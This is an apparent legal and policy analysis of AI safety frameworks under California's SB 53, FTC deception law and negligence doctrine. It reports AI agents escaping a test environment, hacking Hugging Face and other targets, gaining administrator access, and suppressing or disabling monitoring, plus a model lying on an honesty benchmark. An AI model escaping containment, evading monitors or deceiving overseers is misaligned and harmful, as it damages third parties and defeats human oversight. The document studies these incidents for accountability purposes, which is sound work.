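In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. The framework covers cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The framework sets out three tiers for most of these risks. For example, a model reaches the second loss-of-control tier if it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests.

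In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. The models' system cards had no sections matching the four categories. The Midas Project objected most strongly to the absence of a loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks.

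Forlini describes the new framework as a commitment to give every model a tier in all four categories, but OpenAI commits only to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except for the risk that a model improves itself. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to assign for that risk.

Other sentences in the same document lack this qualification. OpenAI states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control harms, and that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It could hardly do that review for loss of control without having assigned a tier. The fairest reading of the whole document is that OpenAI may leave out a tier for a good reason, but it gave Fortune no reason for leaving out all of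 them.

OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers without publishing them. In that case, it may have followed its framework but violated SB 53's separate requirement to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. If it never assigned the tiers, the more natural charge is that it failed to comply with the framework. Only the company's internal records would show which happened.

### Does an equivalent test satisfy a promise?

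OpenAI's best defence may be that its Preparedness assessments did the same work under another name. The two documents overlap unevenly:

| Risk in the Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers defined | Nearest category in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | Cybersecurity, where "High" and "Critical" closely match Tiers 2 and 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Biological and chemical |
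| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | AI self-improvement, which covers only part of the risk |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

The defense is strong for cyber offense. OpenAI defines High and Tier 2 in almost the same words, so the label "Tier 3" would add little for a reader who knows that Astra is Critical. If a court fined OpenAI for omitting the label, it would be punishing a clerical failure.

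The defence is much weaker for loss of control. A model could be a poor AI researcher and still be good at deceiving its overseers, so a self-improvement test cannot cover the whole category. Other tests might cover some of what it misses. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published results from Apollo Research, a safety lab, which found strong sabotage skills but low rates of covert deception. Similar results for a later model would help OpenAI show that it kept its promise only if it had used them to decide whether the risk of losing control was acceptable, and not just for research.

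Google may also have relied on old tests where it had promised new ones. According to Gallagher, it promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think reasoning mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first responded that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. If the promise exists because an update may change the model, old results cannot fulfil it. The further tests could have fulfilled it, but Google did not describe them in enough detail for an outsider to tell.

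### One company, two frameworks

OpenAI told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but the company accepts only a different document as binding under SB 53.

The difference matters most for very dangerous models. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework has no automatic halt, even though its top cyber tier describes nearly the same capability. In that document, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and it may approve further development where the risk is acceptable. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the stronger promise was in the Preparedness Framework, which SB 53 may not cover.

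The Attorney General could argue that the legally binding framework incorporates the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it approves releases. Contracts often incorporate other documents by reference, and a court might treat this appendix the same way. The promise to halt would be harder to incorporate, because OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law.

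The February accusation is different because it predates the newer framework. In its reported reply, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant and did not argue that it lacked legal force. Nolan's two articles show how the position changed. She described the commitments as legally binding under California law in February and the Preparedness Framework as voluntary in July.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Gallagher criticises its legal document for defining risk tiers without tying binding safeguards to them. OpenAI's document has the same weakness, since it promises "appropriate" mitigations without listing any for particular tiers. However, if courts also enforced every voluntary policy, companies would have good reason to stop publishing promises that exceed the legal minimum.

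### Who decides what the words mean?

Gallagher notes that no independent body can resolve a dispute over what a framework means before a release. The Attorney General can challenge the developer's interpretation only by suing, and a judge might settle the dispute years after the model came out.

In contract law, courts may read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, because that party could have written it more clearly. Courts usually apply this rule only as a last resort, and a safety framework is not a contract. OpenAI could argue that courts should read unclear penal rules in the defendant's favour, because people need fair warning of what the law forbids, but that argument is much weaker when the defendant wrote the rule.

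Administrative law offers a closer comparison, since agencies also interpret rules they have written. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reading only if the rule remains genuinely ambiguous after they have tried to interpret it themselves. The reading must also be reasonable and reflect the agency's considered judgment, not a position adopted for convenience in litigation. OpenAI's reading of "High" might count as reasonable, but the company announced it on the same day it needed to rely on it. A developer also lacks the public authority that justifies deferring to an agency.

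These considerations favour interpreting a framework against the developer that wrote it when the ordinary meaning of the words supports the stricter duty. The developer can easily protect itself by amending the text. But this approach would give developers another reason to write vaguely, and many frameworks already lack detail. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18 per cent, and many elements were missing or under-specified.

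A strict approach would not settle every dispute. The Preparedness Framework's Critical level includes models that can find previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. After the July hack, Johnston thought OpenAI's models met that definition on a plain reading, but he conceded that the phrase might require a more severe kind of flaw than the models had used. OpenAI's legal framework uses the same phrase to define Tier 3, so the uncertainty now affects a binding document.

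An exception is easier to reject when it appears nowhere in the framework's text. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that benchmark. Gallagher reports that xAI thought the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.

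### When does a breach matter?

SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks and does not limit that duty to important promises. It uses the word "material" for changes to a framework and for false statements, but not for this duty. A developer that ran a promised test three days late would therefore seem to violate the Act, but because the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, a court could impose a very small fine.

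A useful measure of severity is whether the missing step could have changed the decision to release the model. Assigning Astra a cyber tier probably could not have changed it, because OpenAI had already given the model its highest cyber rating. A loss-of-control assessment might have, especially after the July incident. On the Midas Project's reading, the February breach was also serious, because OpenAI lacked a safeguard rather than only a label.

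### Testing inside the company

The Hugging Face hack exposed a different limit of SB 53. California concluded that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack injured nobody. Before the bill passed, legislators had narrowed parts of the definition to cover only events that actually caused harm.

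One category of reportable incident, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI's evaluation was meant to test the models' hacking skills, not to elicit an escape, so the break-out was arguably reportable under this category if the models used deception to get out. The state's conclusion implies that it did not accept this argument.

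SB 53's duties on in-house use cover some internal activity, but OpenAI interprets them narrowly in its framework. The framework applies to externally deployed models and, only "in some cases", to internal models that might get around oversight. An experimental model under test could fall outside those cases, and the Attorney General would then have no promise to enforce.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake by signing it after vetoing Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047. The two bills' rules on incident reporting support Wiener's view. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A developer could still have disputed whether the July hack raised that risk, but the absence of injuries would not by itself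 have ruled out a duty to report.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wants the rules to go beyond incident reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced no case under SB 53 itself. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the Midas Project's first accusation. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. An unfair competition claim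 can rest on a breach of SB 53, so the Act could still play a part in the case, though the state could also win without any ruling on whether OpenAI followed its framework.

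## Deception law and public statements about safety

A government does not need an AI law to act against a developer that misdescribes its safety practices. Since 1938 the Federal Trade Commission Act has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and every American state has a similar law. These laws do not require a company to publish a safety framework, but they can apply to what the company writes in one. California relied on its version when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

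### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency in the United States. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained when it considers a company's conduct deceptive. It looks for three things:

1. a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers;
2. consumers who interpret it reasonably in the circumstances;
3. materiality, meaning that the point is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about the product.

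The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, or that it succeeded.

xAI's promise not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark is precise enough to try this on, and its coding model exceeded that limit a week later. The FTC lists failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices, so a broken promise can meet the first condition. xAI's defence, that the limit did not cover a coding model, would probably fail even if some reasonable readers shared that interpretation. When a statement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the agency holds the seller liable for the false one.

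The same rule would hurt OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the company conceded that its wording could suggest a broader duty than it had meant. Under SB 53, a court would have to decide which reading of the framework was correct, while in a deception case the government would need to show only that the stricter reading was reasonable.

The second condition depends on the audience. If a company addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the statement. A hospital's technology department will notice qualifications that a casual ChatGPT user would miss, so a caveat in an appendix gives a developer some protection against a complaint from the hospital. That protection is much weaker if the developer also advertises the model to everyone as rigorously tested, because fine print may not correct a misleading headline.

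The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, meaning that they matter to consumers. Part of its reasoning is that a business would not pay to advertise a feature unless it thought customers cared. That inference is weaker for a safety framework, which a company may publish because SB 53 requires it or because the company made a commitment to governments at Seoul. xAI could argue that it wrote the MASK limit for regulators and that no customer chose its coding model because of that limit. The argument would be hard to win, because people who use a model for work have an obvious interest in how often it lies.

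The FTC is also more cautious about suing over inexpensive products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who lies about them loses repeat business. By contrast, hardly any customer of a frontier AI developer can check whether it ran a promised test.

Much still depends on the kind of sentence. These hypothetical examples show how the FTC's policy would probably apply:

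| Statement | Kind | When it could be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is in our DNA" | Puffery, an exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously | Rarely |
| "We believe our safeguards are sufficient" | Opinion | If the company does not believe it, or misstates the basis for it |
| "We aim to test each model for eight weeks" | Goal | If the company has no such aim or has given it up |
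| "We test each model for eight weeks before release" | Fact | If it is untrue |

A developer might also invoke the First Amendment, which protects corporate statements on public affairs more strongly than advertising. The FTC (2016) restated its test in a policy on disguised advertisements, but limited that policy to commercial speech. A safety framework partly describes a product and partly contributes to a political debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), however, the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, because Nike made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. A developer's account of how it tests its models fits that description well.

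### How privacy policies became enforceable

Privacy policies also began as voluntary statements. In the 1990s no general federal law required American websites to have one, and companies published them partly to persuade Congress that self-regulation would work. The FTC then started to treat the policies as promises and accused companies that broke them of deception. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog report in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that almost all the cases settled, so judges ruled on few of them, but lawyers studied each settlement to learn what the agency would expect of their clients. Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC gradually moved from enforcing a company's literal words to enforcing broader expectations of adequate security.

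An early case involved an email service that Eli Lilly, the maker of the antidepressant Prozac, ran to remind people to take their medication. In June 2001 an employee emailed all 669 subscribers at once, with every address visible to every recipient. Although the disclosure was unintentional, the FTC argued that Lilly's promise of confidentiality implied that it had taken appropriate steps to keep that promise. Lilly had not properly trained or supervised the employee, and nobody had tested the mailing program before it ran.

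Lilly paid the FTC nothing in the 2002 settlement, but it agreed not to misrepresent its protections again and to set up a security programme with designated staff, a risk assessment and an annual written review. It separately paid eight states a total of $160,000. By the FTC's reasoning in that case, a developer that promises to keep dangerous models contained during testing also implies that it has trained its staff and checked the containment, even if it mentions neither in its framework.

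The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties if the company then violates the order that settled the case. Facebook paid nothing when it settled charges about its privacy settings in 2011. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

A 2018 judgment in favour of LabMD, a small medical laboratory, limits what such orders can require. File-sharing software on a work computer had exposed the records of about 9,300 patients. The FTC argued that the weak security was itself an unfair practice, without accusing LabMD of breaking a promise, and ordered the laboratory to adopt a "reasonably designed" security programme. A federal appeals court assumed that careless security could be unfair but threw out the order because it did not tell LabMD what to do or stop doing. If the FTC later accused the laboratory of violating the order,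 experts might disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed a particular measure, and the order would give a judge no basis for deciding who was right.

The ruling does not prevent a jury from applying a standard of reasonable care in a negligence case. A jury judges past conduct once, whereas an order threatens punishment for future conduct and so has to give clear instructions. A developer's own framework can supply those instructions. A regulator could copy a rule such as "no test model may reach the internet without written approval from the head of security" directly into an order. If the framework promised only "appropriate" containment, an order that copied it would be too vague, as the order in LabMD was.

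### California's allegations against OpenAI

The Attorney General of California alleges in the complaint of 16 November 2026 that hundreds of AI agents, running on experimental OpenAI models, left the company's research environment in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) puts the number at 700. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI had allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

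The state also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from models during experiments. A developer has to remove them to find out what a model can do, as Anthropic did for its bioweapon trial, so doing so is not careless in itself. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI removed the safeguards in a testing environment that it knew, or should have known, could not contain the models.

OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's complaint describes unauthorised access to code databases, public information sites and a foreign government's health data, and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in which agents gained administrator-level access. The total is a poor measure of severity because it may include trivial escapes. To get the details, Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according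 to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He now accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

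The deception claim is based on the contrast between these events and OpenAI's public statements. According to the Attorney General of California, the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running software). He alleges that OpenAI in fact "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

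If OpenAI did describe its oversight as constant, the state has a strong argument. "Constant" is a claim of fact, and a company that learns of a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim was not watching constantly. "Robust" is closer to opinion, and OpenAI could say it honestly held that opinion until July. Boone reports that Bonta also relies on OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used in-house could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure would help his case more if the weakness already existed when OpenAI gave the assurances.

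The state makes all these allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes they are true but does not claim direct knowledge. No court has yet tested them.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The Attorney General does not have to prove that the business intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on a deceptive statement or lost money.

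California courts have not settled on one test for "unfair" practices, but a common one weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. This resembles the balancing test in negligence law, and the state could win under it even if OpenAI had never spoken publicly about safety. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes Bonta's version of the principle: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards."

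A practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates some other law, and SB 53 is an obvious candidate. The state does not mention SB 53 in the complaint's caption or in the opening paragraphs, which set out its theory of the case. But the caption would not have to cite it, because the claim formally arises under the Unfair Competition Law even when it rests on a violation of another statute. The state could rely on SB 53 now or seek to add it later.

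If the state proved under SB 53 that OpenAI broke its published framework, it would not have to show that the framework had misled anyone. But OpenAI applies that framework to internal models only "in some cases", and the "internal policies" in the complaint may be different documents. California had also concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. The broader claims avoid these difficulties, which may be why the state emphasized them.

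The public nuisance claim does not depend on OpenAI's statements either. In California, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with health, property or public life that affects a considerable number of people. Barmann reports that the state fears harm to power grids, hospital systems, emergency infrastructure and banks. The state argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, according to the summary in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

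The best-known modern precedent in California is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The state attributes similar knowledge to OpenAI. The harms are harder to compare because lead paint was still on the walls when the case came to court, while the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The state therefore has to show a continuing danger to many people, and the 80 other incidents matter more for that than the hack.

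### What the state wants, and OpenAI's answer

The state is asking for an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Boone reports that this would include making the defendant give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky.

The penalties could exceed those under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single breach. Courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A court would have more trouble counting violations in OpenAI's case if the company made its assurances in a few documents on its website rather than in thousands of brochures.

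The injunction may matter more than the money, but the LabMD ruling shows how hard it is to enforce a vague one. The ruling does not bind California's courts, but any court would have the same difficulty punishing violations of an order to use "adequate safeguards". OpenAI may have supplied more precise terms itself. In a statement quoted by Lecher, the company said after the hack that it was creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access, tightening control over model weights and putting more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. A court could order OpenAI to keep those measures in place and define each one. The company's own description of its precautions would then become a legal standard that it could not change without the court's permission.

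OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem all the major labs have found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He told Boone that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also called its dealings with the Attorney General constructive.

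If OpenAI misdescribed its oversight, equally poor oversight at rival labs is not a defense to the deception claim. That argument is stronger against the unfairness and nuisance claims, where a court must decide how much precaution was reasonable and may consider what the rest of the industry did.

### Other lawsuits under general law

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the hack. The Florida Attorney General alleges that they put speed to market ahead of user safety while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The complaint has ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, and the state can seek up to $10,000 per violation. The case concerns harm to people who used a finished product, such as self-harm and addiction among minors, so Florida can more easily connect OpenAI's assurances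 to customers who might have chosen differently.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of attorneys general also demanded information from OpenAI after the July incident. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law group brought its own suit in California over the hack.

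Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents involving several companies' models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

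Since 2004, private claimants, unlike Bonta, have had to show that the unfair practice cost them money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this condition if it spends staff time and other resources responding to a practice that threatens its mission. The four groups may therefore be able to sue, but the remedy they want is far more drastic than an order to test models safely.

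### The Federal Trade Commission and AI developers

The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI in July 2023, covering consumer harm and data security, and asked how the company assessed risks before it released a model. In September 2025 it began a wider inquiry into chatbots that act as companions, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The agency used its power to collect information for a study without accusing anyone of an offence. By the end of 2025 it had neither published findings from the study nor announced charges from the OpenAI investigation.

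Neither inquiry focuses on the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address, but the FTC has shown that it will compare an AI company's claims with test results. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC said the detector was only 53 per cent accurate in tests on general writing. The settlement bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. A developer that published a false score from a safety test could face the same kind of case.

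Federal policy has become less favourable to a wide use of this power. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI and when it overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. In the same month the agency cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews, and cited the administration's AI policy. The Rytr order concerned the supply of a tool that others might misuse, so its cancellation does not protect a company that lies about its own product. But the cancellation suggests that states will bring most of the ambitious cases for now.

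### Vague promises, unread documents and silence

American courts often refuse to treat a statement of ideals as a promise. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a shareholder suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, because the court considered the code inherently "aspirational". Consumer law can be stricter than the securities law applied in that case, but a developer accused of deception would certainly cite the ruling. Anthropic's current policy includes recommendations for the whole industry that the company does not promise to follow if others don't. If Anthropic ignored one of these recommendations, a charge of deception would fail unless the company had elsewhere given the impression of following it.

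Developers can also change their promises. In 2004, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, the seller of the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, which had rewritten its privacy policy and then rented out personal details collected under the old one. Gateway had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The old promise still applied to the old data, but a safety framework rarely involves anything comparable to that data. If a developer openly cuts its testing period from eight weeks to four before it starts work on a new model, no customer has given it anything under the earlier promise for that model. Deception law would apply to the change only if the company concealed it or kept advertising the longer period.

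Few customers read a safety framework before they subscribe to a chatbot. This does not defeat a case by the FTC or a state, just as it does not for privacy policies, which few people read either. The comparison is imperfect, because a privacy policy tells readers what will happen to their own data, while a framework mostly concerns dangers to strangers. If criminals used a model to disable a hospital's computers, the injured patients might never have heard of the developer. They could not plausibly say that its framework had misled them, so their claim would have to rest on negligence.

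Because deception law applies only to what a company communicates, its lawyers may advise it to communicate less. A developer that never described its sandboxes would face no claim that it misdescribed them, even if its containment was worse than OpenAI's. The FTC can act against omissions, but mainly when an omission makes another statement misleading. SB 53 closes part of this gap because it requires large developers to publish a framework and also bans false statements about catastrophic risk. But developers can still make the framework as uninformative as the ten required topics allow.

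## How courts weigh industry custom and a company's own policies

The hospital patients could bring a negligence claim even if the developer had published nothing about safety. A safety framework can still affect the outcome, because courts let both sides present evidence of what others in the industry do and what the defendant's own rules required. The leading American case on how much weight that evidence carries involved two tugboats and their radios.

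### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only shelter before New York. A gale reached them off Atlantic City the next day, and one barge from each tow sank. Four other tugs on the same route had gone into the breakwater, and three of their captains testified that radio weather reports had influenced them. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radios, but the sets belonged to the captains, one was homemade, and neither worked properly.

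In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugs' owner argued that it had no duty, statutory or otherwise, to provide a radio. The trial judge, Coxe (1931), agreed that no statute required one but held the owner liable. One captain had testified that 90 per cent of coastal tugs carried radios, and Coxe concluded that the practice was almost universal and that the owner had not followed it.

On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper* (2d Cir. 1932), Judge Learned Hand upheld the result but not this reasoning. He found no general custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the others left the matter to their crews. He still held the owner liable, because a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable and gave warnings that a tug could get in no other way. Hand wrote that reasonable care is usually common care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that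 courts ultimately decide what care requires.

That passage made the case famous, but Hand did not strictly need it. The trade was divided over radios ("some had them, some did not"), and he thought it enough to say that the tugs with radios were right and the others "too slack". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes going without a radio as common practice, which makes the ruling sound bolder than it was. The narrower reading is closer to frontier AI, where developers' precautions also differ.

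OpenAI replied to California that all the major labs have found the same problem. That would be relevant evidence in a negligence case, but under *The T.J. Hooper* it could not be a complete defence.

### Evidence, but not the standard

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, following a custom is evidence that the defendant took care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but a jury may find otherwise in either case. H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, part of an open legal casebook, quotes the Restatement's comment that complying with custom confirms that someone "has behaved in an ordinary way", which is not quite the same as behaving carefully. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, compliance with industry customs or standards "is evidence of ordinary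 care, but it is not conclusive".

Departing from custom probably hurts a defendant more than following it helps. According to GovAI, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. A defendant can hardly claim that a precaution was unaffordable or unheard of when nearly every competitor takes it. However, nearly all companies in an industry may omit a precaution only because it costs money and the likely victims are strangers.

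Courts have traditionally treated medicine differently. A doctor who followed the profession's accepted practice had met the standard of care, and jurors could not usually decide that the whole profession was too lax. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) points out that this deference mostly benefits members of self-regulating professions. Careless doctors can lose their licences as well as being held liable in court, whereas engineers don't need a licence to build AI models.

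Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, nevertheless suggests that a customary standard may suit AI better, because practices are changing quickly and differ between applications. Under it, a developer that followed a recognised minority approach would have taken due care even if most of the field thought the approach unsafe. Courts could still punish plainly unacceptable practices, and would need expert testimony on what the custom was. But the proposal would heavily protect frontier developers while they are still inventing their customs. Also, unlike patients, who can ask for a second opinion, the people most exposed to a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen may never have dealt with the developer.

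The medical rule is losing support. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved a Restatement on medical malpractice that bases the standard of care on what a reasonable physician would do. Custom informs that standard but does not determine it, as UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as a move towards a more patient-centred idea of reasonable care. State courts can keep the old rule, but a developer seeking the same treatment as doctors would be asking them to extend a doctrine that the institute has abandoned.

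### The Hand formula

Hand's best-known account of what care requires is his Second Circuit opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York harbour, and the row broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, because the bargee who looked after her had been ashore for 21 hours. She sank with her cargo of flour.

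The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame because the bargee was away. Hand used the formula *B* < *P* × *L*, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of the loss multiplied by its size.

Hand put no figures into the formula. An accident was reasonably foreseeable because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and the January days were short. Hand accepted that a barge should not be the bargee's "prison", but he thought it fair to expect someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether a bargee also had to be aboard at night, and allowed that custom might settle that question.

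Invented figures show how the formula would apply to a frontier model. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help criminals attack hospital computers. The chance that it makes a major attack possible is 1 in 100, and such an attack would cause $4 billion in losses. Another month of testing and repairs would cost $20 million and reduce the chance of an attack by three-quarters. Because the precaution is only partly effective, the burden has to be compared with the expected loss it would avoid:

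0.01 × 0.75 × $4 billion = $30 million

The delay costs less than that, so a careful developer would wait. But suppose the estimate of 1 in 100 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Chance of a major attack | Expected loss that the delay would avoid | Does reasonable care require the $20 million delay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3 million | No |
| 1 in 100 | $30 million | Yes |
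| 1 in 10 | $300 million | Yes |

The answer changes at a probability of about 1 in 150. Current tests of frontier models cannot reliably distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, so each side could probably find a credible expert. If jurors could not choose between the experts, the patients would lose, because they must prove negligence.

Yet uncertainty about the probability does not by itself justify skipping the precaution, because a careful person allows for the chance that the danger is large. If the three estimates in the table are equally likely, the average probability is 3.7 per cent, and the delay would avoid an expected loss of $111 million, more than five times its cost.

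Cheap precautions are easier to judge. A filter that cost $2 million and worked as well as the delay would be worth using even at the lowest estimate. Courts applying negligence law can therefore be fairly confident that a developer should have used an inexpensive safeguard, but they have much less guidance on whether a developer should have postponed or cancelled a model. British safety law favours precaution in close cases, requiring an operator to act unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

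A developer's framework can limit what it can plausibly argue about the probability of harm. If the company wrote that models above a certain level were too dangerous to release without particular safeguards, and then released such a model without them, it would struggle to persuade a jury that the risk was negligible.

### Other developers' frameworks as evidence of custom

The patients' lawyers could use rival developers' frameworks to show that the industry had adopted a precaution the defendant omitted. A tenant made a similar argument in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), after the glass door of his shower shattered and cut him badly. He showed that landlords had long installed shatterproof glass in bathrooms. New York's highest court held that a jury could find negligence on that evidence, although it ordered a new trial for another reason.

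Defendants can rely on custom too. In *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School*, as summarised by Justia, a foul ball hit a baseball player standing in an unprotected part of the dugout. The Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had not let the school present evidence of custom.

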